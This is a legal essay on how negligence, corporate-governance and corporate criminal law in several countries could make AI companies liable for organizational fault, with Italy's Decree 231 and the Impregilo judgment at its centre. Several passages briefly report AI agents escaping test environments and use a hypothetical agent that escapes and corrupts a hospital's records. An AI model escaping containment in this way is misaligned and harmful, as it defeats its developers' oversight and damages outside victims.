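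Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. It is wider than organizational fault because the employer answers even for the negligence of a carefully chosen delegate, but much narrower because the employer owes it only to its own employees. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists the treatment of hospital patients as another non-delegable duty and describes how such a duty could apply to AI. A July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, gives the example of a public hospital trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability to an injured patient by blaming a defect in the tool.

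According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, non-delegable duties are rare, and the Supreme Court set out their defining features in *Woodland v Essex* (2013), where a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. One feature is an existing relationship that puts the claimant in the defendant's care, as with a pupil or a patient. A stranger whose network an AI agent attacks has no such relationship with the company and would have to prove ordinary negligence. German law is broader on this point, because the duties under section 823(1) can protect anyone endangered by a hazard.

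American courts developed the closest counterpart in claims against hospitals. Many doctors who treat patients in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital is often not vicariously liable for their mistakes. *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, decided in Illinois in 1965, is the usual starting point for liability based on the hospital's own negligence. The clearest list of duties comes from *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, decided by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in 1991. Linda Thompson, who was taking a blood thinner for a heart condition, went to the hospital after a car accident. She suffered a brain hemorrhage that left her partly paralyzed, and alleged that the hospital had failed to monitor her treatment. The court allowed her claim to proceed and held that a hospital owes patients four duties:

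- to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate facilities and equipment
- to select and retain only competent physicians
- to oversee everyone who practices medicine within its walls
- to formulate, adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies to ensure quality care

Under these duties, a patient can sue the hospital without first showing that a particular doctor was negligent. The patient must still show that the hospital knew or should have known of the defect or procedure that caused the harm, and that the hospital's negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

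A hospital's duty to adopt and enforce rules is close to the purpose of a safety framework. A hospital breaches this duty if it has no adequate rule or has a good rule that nobody follows. If a hospital's duties were owed to the public instead of to patients, they would describe much of what an AI company should do. But extending these duties to the public is difficult because a hospital accepts patients into its care, while an AI company may never have heard of the people its agents harm. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a similar claim against a nursing home in 2012, but extending the doctrine to AI companies would be a much larger step because nursing homes also take people into their care.

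### Delaware's duty runs to the company

Delaware law governs the internal affairs of many American companies, including Anthropic, and it has a duty that sounds like the duty to organize. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery suggested that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. But a victim of a badly organized company cannot sue under this duty, because directors owe it to the company. A shareholder who sues over a breach normally does so on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

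The threshold is bad faith, which is much harder to prove than negligence. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A board that sets up a mediocre system and reads its reports has probably done enough, even if a reasonable board would have done better.

Some claims do get as far as discovery. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for keeping directors informed about food safety. In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied that reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board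 committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety. The judge acknowledged that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but that corporate law was concerned with the harm to the company and its stockholders. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

These cases are still useful for judging AI companies' governance provisions, because the courts ask whether a board receives regular reports on the risk most central to the business. For a frontier company, that risk includes severe harm from its models. But a finding that directors acted in good faith would not show that the company met the standard of care it owed to outsiders. German law sometimes lets outsiders sue managers personally for organizational fault, though Matusche-Beckmann considers the case law allowing this problematic.

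### Applying the duty to AI

Several legal scholars argue that AI creates a gap in liability for organizations. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls it the "enterprise responsibility gap," in which a company benefits from what an AI system does autonomously, but no doctrine connects the system's acts to the company. Mukherjee and Chang add that autonomy makes control and foreseeability, the traditional bases of vicarious liability, less clear.

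The duty to organize avoids part of this problem, because a court can examine the company's arrangements without attributing the AI system's acts to anyone. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) similarly focuses on negligence in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. Foreseeability remains an obstacle, since a company need not guard against dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, so AI companies will find it hard to argue that such escapes are unforeseeable.

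*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) describes the duty in more detail. It deals with decisions in which a person can accept or reject an AI system's output before it causes damage. Under German law, a business must select, instruct and supervise its employees. Mayrhofer argues that in principle the same duties apply to its AI systems, and that the business must also coordinate its employees and AI systems. A company could therefore have a competent reviewer and a good AI system and still be at fault for how it combined them.

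Mayrhofer uses experiments to show why coordination matters. In one, physicians diagnosed patients from radiological data. Those who received no AI advice were right about 77% of the time, compared with about 55% for those who received incorrect AI advice. In another, participants had to identify which of three items matched a fourth in length, which people working alone got right about 98% of the time. Participants followed wrong advice in about 27% of the tasks when the experimenters attributed it to an AI, and in about 19% when they attributed it to humans.

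People also make the opposite mistake of trusting a model too little. In a forecasting experiment, participants who had seen a statistical model make errors preferred a human adviser, even when they had also seen the model perform better. A company cannot assume that a person will catch an AI system's errors just because that person has to approve its output.

The standard of care limits what a company has to do about this. German courts require only measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". A measure is possible if established expert knowledge offers a solution that works in practice. Mayrhofer's candidate measures include having reviewers write down their own opinion before seeing the AI's, giving them advice from a second AI system, training them to question both the system's judgment and their own, and telling them why the task matters. The law also limits which measures count as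 possible, so a company could not defend using fake explanations to increase trust.

For reasonableness, Mayrhofer starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of damage without it, and L is the size of that damage. Suppose that a second review costs $50,000 and would eliminate a one in a thousand chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so omitting the review is negligent. Mayrhofer argues that the same cost is a lighter burden for a wealthy company, and that courts may therefore demand more of market leaders than of start-ups. A precaution can also create new risks. Experience with a reliable system helps reviewers understand it, but may also lead them to stop checking it.

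The analysis applies most directly to frontier companies when their staff approve test results graded by an AI system or code written by one. If a framework promises "human review" and the reviewers approve whatever the system recommends, the company has nominally kept its promise but may still have breached its duty to organize. Mayrhofer's findings are less useful where an agent acts without human involvement. The requirement of established expert knowledge could protect AI companies on technical questions that researchers have not solved, but it would offer little protection to a company that failed to assign someone to check a connection.

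Proof would remain difficult in all these cases. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach if the defendant refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Mayrhofer had reservations about the proposal because one of its recitals suggested that it excluded damage caused by a person acting on an AI system's advice.

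### Pure economic loss

The most important limit on these doctrines is that the rights listed in section 823(1) do not include a person's wealth as such. The section therefore does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. The fowl pest farmer could recover because her chickens were her property. A feed merchant who lost sales when the chickens died would have had no claim under that section, however badly the vaccine company was organized.

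English law makes a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's employees negligently cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit it would have made on four further melts during the power cut. American courts apply comparable rules, with exceptions that vary by state.

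One reason for the limit is that a single careless act can cause unpredictable financial losses to a huge number of people. Computer networks make this problem much worse. An AI agent that disabled a payment system could stop thousands of shops from trading without damaging anything they own. Safety frameworks are meant to prevent this kind of harm, yet most of the shops could not sue in negligence.

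Corrupted data is a harder case. German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that stored it. This would help a hospital that keeps patient records on its own servers, but a hospital that rents storage from a cloud provider does not own the disks. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software and compensates for destroyed or corrupted data, but it excludes data that the victim uses for professional purposes, which would include the hospital's records.

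German law has two main exceptions in delict. Section 826 covers pure economic loss that the defendant caused intentionally and immorally, so it does not cover loss caused by a company that merely organized itself badly. Section 823(2) covers breaches of statutes that protect individual interests. Bader gives criminal law as a typical source of such statutes, but the German offenses of deleting data and sabotaging computers require intent. A statute on AI safety could fill the gap if courts decided that legislators meant it to protect individual victims as well as the public.

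Contract law covers financial loss much more readily. *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht* explains that section 278 also makes a party to a contract liable for its helpers' faults, without the excuse available under section 831. An AI company's customers may therefore have a claim, subject to any limits on liability they accepted when they signed up. The shops that lost a day's trade probably had no contract with the company.

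## Defective organization as an offence

A prosecutor or regulator can act even where the victims of a badly organized company have no claim in negligence. Several countries punish defective organization, either as a crime or as an administrative offence, which usually leads to a fine. Most of these laws apply only if someone has committed an underlying crime (the predicate offence). The court then asks whether a better-organized company would have prevented it. A few of these laws apply even if no individual has committed an offence.

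Italian law offers the closest parallel to enforcing a safety framework, because a company's liability can depend on an internal document that it is generally not required to write.

### Italy's compliance models

Italian courts have been able to punish companies for their employees' crimes since Legislative Decree 231 of 2001. The legislature called this liability administrative, but the law firm Willkie explains that criminal courts decide it in criminal proceedings. Under article 5, a company is liable only if a senior manager, or someone under a senior manager's supervision, committed an offence in the company's interest or to its advantage. The company is not liable if that person acted only for their own benefit or a third party's.

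The offence must also be on the decree's list, which legislators have lengthened considerably since 2001. The list includes bribery, market manipulation, unauthorized access to computers, and manslaughter through breaches of workplace safety rules. For most offences the maximum fine is about €1.5 million, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. Courts can also confiscate profits and ban a company from certain activities, such as contracting with the state.

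A company can avoid liability by having a compliance model, a set of internal rules for preventing crimes. If a senior manager committed the offence, article 6 requires the company to prove four things, which CDP's *Organization, Management and Control Model* sets out in its own summary of the decree:

- Before the offence, the company's management had adopted and effectively applied a model capable of preventing offences of that kind.
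- The company had given a supervisory body, with independent powers of initiative and control, the task of monitoring the model and keeping it up to date.
- The supervisory body had carried out that task adequately.
- The manager committed the offence by fraudulently evading the model.

Article 7 makes the company liable for an offence by a more junior employee if poor supervision made the offence possible. The company avoids that liability if it had effectively applied a suitable model before the offence.

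The decree also prescribes what a model must contain. The company has to identify the activities in which someone could commit an offence, set procedures for making decisions and managing money, require staff to keep the supervisory body informed, and discipline those who break the rules. Much of this resembles the governance provisions of a safety framework.

A fire at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin, which killed seven workers in 2007, shows why the supervisory body has to be independent. A court fined the company €1 million in 2011. It found, among other defects, that the supervisory body included the manager responsible for workplace safety, who would have had to check his own department.

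Article 6 allows companies to base their models on codes of conduct drawn up by trade associations and sent to the Ministry of Justice, which can comment on whether they are adequate. The best-known code is the guidelines of Confindustria, the main employers' federation. In a position paper on reforming the decree, Confindustria (2025) describes the arrangement as "state-private co-regulation", in which companies help to prevent crime and receive an exemption from liability in return.

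For about twenty years the courts hardly ever granted that exemption, according to Assonime's *Il progetto di riforma del D.lgs. 231/2001 del Ministero della Giustizia* (2026). They tended to infer from the crime itself that the model was inadequate. Assonime is an association of companies and has an interest in a wider exemption, but its criticism is sound. If a model counts only when it prevents every crime, it can never serve as a defence, because a company needs the defence only after a crime has been committed.

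### The Impregilo judgment

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, rejected this reasoning in a case about the construction company Impregilo. In two press releases in February and March 2003, the company said that the liquidation of a subsidiary would roughly break even and that the subsidiary could repay its debts, although the liquidator's own estimates indicated otherwise. Prosecutors accused the chairman and the chief executive of spreading false information that could move the share price, and charged the company under Decree 231. The case against the two men became time-barred, but the decree allows a court to judge the company anyway if the court is satisfied that the offence took place.

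Impregilo had an organizational model, but it was very brief and largely reproduced Confindustria's guidelines. Its supervisory body was a single employee. A judge in Milan acquitted the company in 2009 and an appeal court agreed, but the Court of Cassation set that decision aside in 2013. The appeal court acquitted Impregilo again in 2014. The Court of Cassation upheld that acquittal in judgment 23401, decided in November 2021 and published in June 2022. Assonime (2025) calculates that the company had by then waited nineteen years.

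The prosecutor argued that following the guidelines could not show that the model was adequate, because Confindustria has no power to make law. The court agreed that such codes are not binding but treated them as a reference point for judging a model. Following an industry code is therefore not a safe harbour, since it does not guarantee a company protection. But a judge who finds fault with a model that follows one must explain why, by identifying the sector's rules or technical norms from which the code departed.

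The court also explained how a judge must identify the precaution that was missing. It based organizational fault on the negligence of an individual, which leads to an inquiry in four steps:

1. Identify the specific precaution that the company omitted or ignored, instead of grading the model as a whole.
2. Check that experience and practice at the time supported that precaution.
3. Check that the crime was the kind of danger the precaution was meant to prevent.
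4. Ask whether the crime would have happened even with the precaution in place. If so, the company is not at fault.

The complaint about Impregilo's supervisory body failed at the fourth step. The body's only member was an employee, who was hardly an independent check on the chairman. But a larger and more independent body would have made no difference, because the two executives had agreed on the false statements spontaneously, and only someone with the power to check the statements in advance could have stopped them. The court held that a supervisory body has no such power, since its task is to monitor the company's preventive rules, not to approve management's decisions.

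The judgment also requires the prosecution to prove organizational fault, even where a senior manager committed the crime. This is hard to reconcile with article 6, which exempts the company "if it proves" that the conditions are met. The requirement is easier to justify on constitutional grounds, because a punitive law that makes the accused prove its own good organization is in tension with the presumption of innocence.

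The comparison with individual negligence has limits. A court can ask what a careful driver would have done and use physics to work out whether the car would have stopped in time. Organizational rules lower the general risk of crime, but it is often impossible to tell whether one of them would have prevented a particular crime. Bianchi, in *Verso un illecito corporativo personale*, a critical note on the judgment, even calls the model's precautionary nature "pseudo".

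Under the four steps, breaches of some parts of an AI company's safety framework would support a prosecution much better than others. In the hypothetical hospital case, the missing check is a specific precaution against this kind of escape, and it would have revealed the open connection. A year-long vacancy in the safety officer's post is much harder to use, because the prosecutor, like a victim suing for damages, would have to show that filling the post would have prevented the escape. The same goes for a quarterly report that never reached the board. The governance provisions that outsiders can most easily verify are thus often the hardest to connect with a particular harm.

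### Reform in Italy

In February 2024 the Justice Ministry set up a working group led by Giorgio Fidelbo, the judge who had presided over the Impregilo case, to revise the decree. The group submitted its proposals in December 2025. On August 4, 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that adopts most of them, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Modelli 231 idonei se rispettano le linee guida associative e le buone prassi* reports. The bill needs Parliament's approval to become law.

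The working group's text makes organizational fault an element of the company's offence, and the prosecution must prove it regardless of the offender's rank. The company would no longer have to show that a senior manager evaded the model by fraud. Judges would have to consider good practice and recognized standards, and give specific reasons for faulting a model that conforms to them. The bill would also authorize the government to revise the list of predicate offences and the penalties, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Modelli 231 semplificati per le piccole e medie imprese* (2026).

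Assonime supports most of the working group's text but objects to its treatment of causation. The drafters want judges to assess the missing precaution "in synergy" with the rest of the company's system, and to check whether other defects in the model contributed to the crime. Assonime reasonably fears that this will bring back general verdicts on whole models, but the drafters' approach suits governance provisions better than the Impregilo test does. A judge could treat the vacant safety post as part of the reason nobody noticed the missing check, without finding that the vacancy alone caused the escape.

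The text also introduces a form of probation, in which a company whose organizational model failed could have the offence extinguished by repairing its organization under a judge's supervision. The original organizational model must have met all the legal requirements, so a company with no procedure for the risky activity would not qualify. Assonime considers this too strict, because a company may lack a procedure simply because it misjudged the risk. AI companies would often be in that position, since a new AI model may have abilities its developers did not expect.

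Judges in Milan also intervene in badly organized companies without relying on the decree. They use powers from the anti-mafia code to place a company under a court-appointed administrator if its business has facilitated certain crimes by others. They have done this to several fashion companies whose subcontractors exploited workers. The companies had negligently failed to check their suppliers, though they had not knowingly taken part. Judges can act while proceedings against the subcontractor are pending, before any court has established the underlying crime. In the fashion cases, they described an informal organization, focused on output and profit, that had grown up alongside the formal one. This would also describe an AI company whose engineers sign containment forms without inspecting anything.

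Assonime objects that these measures damage a company's reputation and freedom to run its business with far fewer procedural safeguards than a trial. It also notes that they have so far been used in only one part of the country. The anti-mafia powers show how quickly a court can reorganize a company when it does not first have to establish guilt, although they do not cover AI accidents in general.

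### Switzerland and Australia

Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes companies liable for offences in two situations. The first paragraph covers any felony or misdemeanor committed in the course of a company's business, if the company's inadequate organization makes it impossible to attribute the act to a particular person. The second paragraph covers a short list of offences that includes bribery, money laundering and terrorist financing. A company is liable for these alongside any individual if it failed to take all the reasonable and necessary organizational measures to prevent the offence. The maximum fine is 5 million francs, but courts can also confiscate profits or order the company to pay their equivalent.

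Convictions have been few, and prosecutors have obtained many of them through summary penalty orders without a trial. In January 2025 the Federal Criminal Court convicted the commodity trader Trafigura of failing to prevent bribery in Angola. The court fined the company 3 million francs and ordered it to give up about $146 million in profits.

An earlier case against the Swiss Post failed because the prosecution did not prove the underlying offence. In 2005 the Post's financial arm paid out 4.6 million francs in cash that came from a fraud. A court of first instance fined the Post for defective organization, but an appeal court acquitted it, and the Federal Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal in 2016. The judges held that the prosecution must prove every element of the underlying offence, including the offender's state of mind. The prosecution had not shown that any employee intentionally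 laundered money, so the Post could not be convicted, however poor its organization was.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company's organization can establish its own guilty mind. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 attributes that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove the authorization or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

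The definition covers both written policies and unwritten habits, so a safety framework and a team's practice of ignoring it would both be evidence of culture. Section 12.4, on negligence, fits the missing check even more closely. A court may combine the conduct of several employees, even if none of them was negligent alone, and may treat inadequate supervision or poor systems for passing on information as evidence of the company's negligence.

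Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions. In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission found that courts had rarely considered the corporate culture rules in the 25 years since Parliament enacted them. One reason is that Parliament excluded them from important areas, such as much of financial services law. Another is that culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. In September 2024 Australia added an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which follows the simpler British design.

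### Britain's two designs

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 bases criminal liability directly on organizational fault. An organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a person's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed that person. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior management organized the activities must also be a substantial element of the breach.

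An organization can be convicted even if no individual committed a crime. The jury must consider whether the organization broke health and safety law, and may consider whether its attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices encouraged or tolerated the failure. It may also take official safety guidance into account. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organization to correct the defects that led to the death and to publicize its conviction.

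Since the act took effect in 2008, prosecutors have won a few dozen convictions, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. The first was in 2011, when Cotswold Geotechnical was fined £385,000 over the death of an employee in a trial pit that collapsed on him. The requirement about senior management favors large companies, because their directors are further from the work that causes deaths. Parliament passed the act largely because the older identification doctrine also favored large companies, but the act removed only part of that bias.

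The second British design punishes a company for failing to prevent someone else's crime. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business or an advantage for it. The company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The company therefore bears the burden of disproving organizational fault.

Most of these cases end in guilty pleas or in agreements that suspend the prosecution, such as Rolls-Royce's in 2017, so courts have explained little about what makes procedures adequate. A jury first considered the defence in 2018, in the case of Skansen, an office refurbishment company of about thirty people that had discovered bribes and reported them itself. Skansen relied on its general ethics policies, its financial controls and its small size, but the jury convicted it.

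The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended this design to fraud. Since September 1, 2025, a large organization has been guilty of an offence if an associated person commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures or that it was reasonable to have none. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The offence has hardly any enforcement record so far because it does not cover conduct before September 2025 and fraud investigations take years.

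### Germany and the Deutsche Wohnen judgment

Germany has no corporate criminal liability but fines companies under the Administrative Offences Act. Under section 130, a business owner commits an offence by intentionally or negligently failing to provide the supervision needed to prevent breaches of the business's duties, if someone then commits a breach that proper supervision would have prevented or made much more difficult. The breach must itself be punishable by a criminal penalty or a fine. Section 30 allows the authorities to fine the company if one of its directors or senior managers committed an offence, including a failure of supervision under section 130.

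A prosecutor therefore does not have to show that a director knew about the original breach, only that the director negligently failed to organize supervision. The penalty is at most €10 million for an intentional offence and €5 million for a negligent one, but the authorities can add the profit the company made. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion for failures of supervision in the department that developed its diesel engines. Only €5 million of this was the penalty itself. The government proposed a separate statute on corporate sanctions in 2020, but the bill lapsed at the next election.

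Requiring a link to a senior person caused problems when EU law imposed duties directly on companies. Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.4 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The regional court thought section 30 required the authority to identify a director or manager who had committed the offence, and closed the case because the authority had not done so. A higher court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the General Data Protection Regulation permitted this requirement.

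The Court of Justice ruled on December 5, 2023 that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified person. The company answers for breaches by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, even if its management neither took part in the breach nor knew about it. The court also rejected strict liability and required the infringement to be intentional or negligent. A company meets that condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking.

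The judgment comes closer to punishing organizational fault than most statutes that mention organization. A regulator compares the company's conduct with a duty that the law places on the company itself, and need not identify which employee failed. European authorities have imposed more than €5 billion in fines under the data protection regulation since 2018, far more enforcement than any of the criminal statutes has produced. The judgment interprets only that regulation, but its reasoning could extend to the EU's AI Act, which also allows fines on providers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches.

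### The missing predicate offence

A person who deliberately did what the agent did to the hospital would have committed a crime in every country discussed here. But the agent cannot commit a crime, and no employee intended or knew about the intrusion.

Italy's list includes unauthorized computer access and damage to data, but both offences require intent. Article 8 of Decree 231 allows a court to judge a company without identifying the offender, but in this case there was no offender. The Swiss rule was written for companies too disorganized for anyone to trace responsibility, but after the Post judgment a prosecutor must still show that someone committed a complete offence. In Germany, section 130 requires a punishable breach, and the relevant computer offences also require intent.

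The British offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud require a human offender who is associated with the company and intends to benefit it or, for fraud, its clients. A criminal who uses a company's model to defraud strangers usually meets neither condition. The fraud offence could apply, however, if an employee lied to customers about safety test results to win a contract. The company would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this.

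Australia's rules come closer to covering the agent. Under the federal computer offences, a person causes unauthorized access or modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who opened the connection did so, and then try to prove the guilty mind from the company's culture. But the main offence of modifying data requires knowledge that the modification is unauthorized, which would be hard to establish if nobody at the company had imagined the intrusion.

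The position changes if people at the company foresaw the danger. In Italian, German and Swiss law, intent includes accepting a result that one recognizes as possible. If an engineer had warned a manager that agents could reach outside networks, and the manager had kept the tests running and accepted that consequence, the manager might have committed the predicate offence. A manager who sincerely but foolishly trusted that nothing would happen would only have been negligent. Since the escapes of 2026, managers can hardly claim that they never considered the possibility, but awareness of a risk does not by itself prove acceptance.

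Much of the difficulty disappears when someone is physically injured, because negligently injuring or killing a person is a crime in many countries. If corrupted records led a British hospital to give a patient a fatal dose, prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter without looking for an individual offender. They would still have to prove that the AI company owed the patient a duty of care and that the way its senior management organized containment fell far below a reasonable standard. Swiss prosecutors could rely on negligent homicide if it was clear that someone at the company had been careless but its disorganization prevented them from identifying that person. Italian law is narrower, since Decree 231 covers negligent killing only where it results from a breach of workplace safety rules.

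Legislators can solve the problem by making the defective precaution itself an offence. Italy's AI law of September 2025 authorized the government to criminalize intentional or negligent failure to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems where the failure puts life, public safety or national security in concrete danger. It also required the government to clarify when companies are liable for AI-related offences. If such a crime were added to the list in Decree 231, it would be a predicate offence that does not depend on anything the agent intended. Slabe's proposed offence, based on preventable harm, addresses the same problem.

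Decree 231 could give a safety framework legal weight. In a prosecution, the company's lawyers would present the framework as its compliance model, and the prosecutor would look for a precaution that the company had omitted or ignored. Often the company would have written that precaution itself, so the prosecutor would not have to persuade a judge that it was sensible and feasible. A vaguer framework would avoid that danger but would be less likely to qualify as a suitable model.

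Most current frameworks would need changes to qualify as organizational models under the Italian decree. They focus on what AI systems can do, while an organizational model has to start from the offences that people in the company might commit. An internal safety officer who reports to the chief executive would struggle to show the independent powers that the decree requires. The frontier AI industry also has no equivalent of Confindustria's guidelines, a detailed industry code that a ministry has had the chance to examine. If frontier companies wrote such a code, following it would count in their favour under the Impregilo judgment, but a judge could still find the code inadequate by pointing to better practice elsewhere.

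## When a company's own rules set the standard of care

Italian judges must consider a company's compliance model when deciding whether to punish the company. American negligence law gives internal rules no fixed role, and courts have disagreed for about a century over what a jury may do with evidence that a business broke its own rules. Their decisions concern hospital bylaws, store manuals and police bulletins, but a voluntary AI safety framework would be the same kind of evidence.

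A company's written rules can matter in a negligence case in three ways. First, they can be evidence of which precautions were feasible and which dangers the company knew about. Second, if other companies follow similar rules, they can be evidence of an industry custom. Both kinds of evidence help a jury decide whether the company breached a duty it already owed. Third, the rules can amount to an undertaking, a commitment to protect others that creates a new duty, usually because someone relied on it.

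### The bylaws in Darling

On November 5, 1960, eighteen-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game. At Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois, John Alexander, the doctor on emergency call, put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and eventually went cold. Over the next three days, Alexander notched the cast, cut it open further and then split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. One witness said the stench in the room was the worst they had smelled since World War II. After two weeks, Darling moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where a surgeon found that swelling or bleeding against the cast had restricted circulation and killed much of the tissue. Several operations failed to save the leg, which was amputated eight inches below the knee.

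Alexander settled for $40,000, and the claim against the hospital went to a jury. Darling's lawyers put three sets of rules into evidence: the state's licensing regulations, the American Hospital Association's accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws. They argued that these rules defined the hospital's duty and that breaking one made the hospital liable for the resulting injury. The hospital replied that a corporation cannot practise medicine and that it owed only the care that hospitals in its community customarily gave. The jury awarded $150,000, or $110,000 after subtracting the settlement.

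In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict without accepting either argument. Justice Schaefer treated the rules much like evidence of custom. They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but they "did not conclusively determine the standard of care", and the trial judge had not told the jury that they did. The court also rejected the hospital's complaint that the jury instructions unfairly singled out certain bylaws and accreditation rules.

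The court needed only one sound basis for the verdict, and it found two. The jury could reasonably have concluded that the hospital had too few trained nurses able to recognize and report the dying tissue. It could also have concluded that the hospital should have reviewed Alexander's work or required him to consult a specialist. Once the nurses saw the danger, they had to tell Alexander and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities.

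These are failures of staffing, review and escalation, which the governance provisions of a safety framework also cover. *Darling* is therefore the most useful American precedent for a lawyer who wants to prove organizational fault with a company's own document. But the court held only that a jury could weigh the bylaws along with much other evidence, and the patient, whose toes had turned dark and cold, had a strong case without them. Two of the three sets of rules also came from outside the hospital, so the decision does not show how much the bylaws alone would have supported the claim.

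### Custom and the tugs without radios

Schaefer relied on a judgment about two tugs as authority on the limits of custom. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that would have sent a prudent master into shelter, and four other tows did shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecast because their personal radio sets were not working. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios.

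In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, along with the owner of the barges, which were in poor condition. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. This passage is broader than the case needed, because Hand found no custom either way. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he held that those who thought a radio necessary were right "and the others too slack". The low price and reasonable reliability of an adequate set also mattered.

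A lawyer could use the same argument against an AI company that lacks a precaution one of its rivals has taken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports this argument by treating the gap between companies as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible. But the one careful tug company had installed its radios, while a framework records only what a company has promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. To prove a custom, a lawyer would need evidence of practice, such as testimony from employees of several companies.

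Some parts of the frameworks are closer to an industry custom than others. According to METR, nearly every framework includes security for model weights, so a company that left its weights unprotected would look like an outlier. Promises to stop training a dangerous model are less common, and a company that kept training one could argue that a third of its peers had never made that promise.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026) argue in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that much of custom's value comes from what an industry has collectively learned over time, and AI companies have had little time to learn. In the reported decisions they surveyed, courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive and rarely treated a departure from one as enough for liability. Their sample is small, but the pattern recurs in cases about railroads, cars, medical devices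 and online platforms.

Their survey also shows how a company might keep a standard out of a case. Some courts have rejected workplace safety rules in suits against manufacturers because those rules bind employers. A framework that covers only released models would face a similar objection if a model escaped during an internal test. Courts are also cautious about using a later standard to prove what people knew earlier, although they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible. A 2026 framework would therefore be weak evidence of what a company should have known in 2024.

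### Rules stricter than the law

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. In its store manual, Wal-Mart told employees to clean up spills immediately, never to leave one unattended and to set out safety cones. Witnesses disagreed about whether the manual covered the garden area. The trial judge told the jury it could consider violations of the manual, which tended to show the care "recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000, which fell to $420,000 because she was partly at fault.

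In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of two errors in a jury instruction about the company's own rules. First, Justice Boehm wrote, a company may adopt a rule for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as attracting customers or keeping merchandise clean, so the rule does not necessarily show what the company considers ordinary care. Second, the company's opinion is irrelevant because the standard of care is objective. Boehm reasoned that a company's sincere belief that its careless practices are reasonable is therefore no defence, and that a company is not negligent merely because it set itself a higher standard than the law requires and failed to meet it.

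Lawyers often cite the case for more than it decided. The holding concerned only one paragraph of a jury instruction. Wal-Mart accepted that the manual was admissible and did not challenge the sentence that allowed the jury to consider violations of it along with other evidence. An Indiana plaintiff could therefore still show a jury a safety framework, but the judge could not tell the jury that it was the company's admission of what ordinary care requires.

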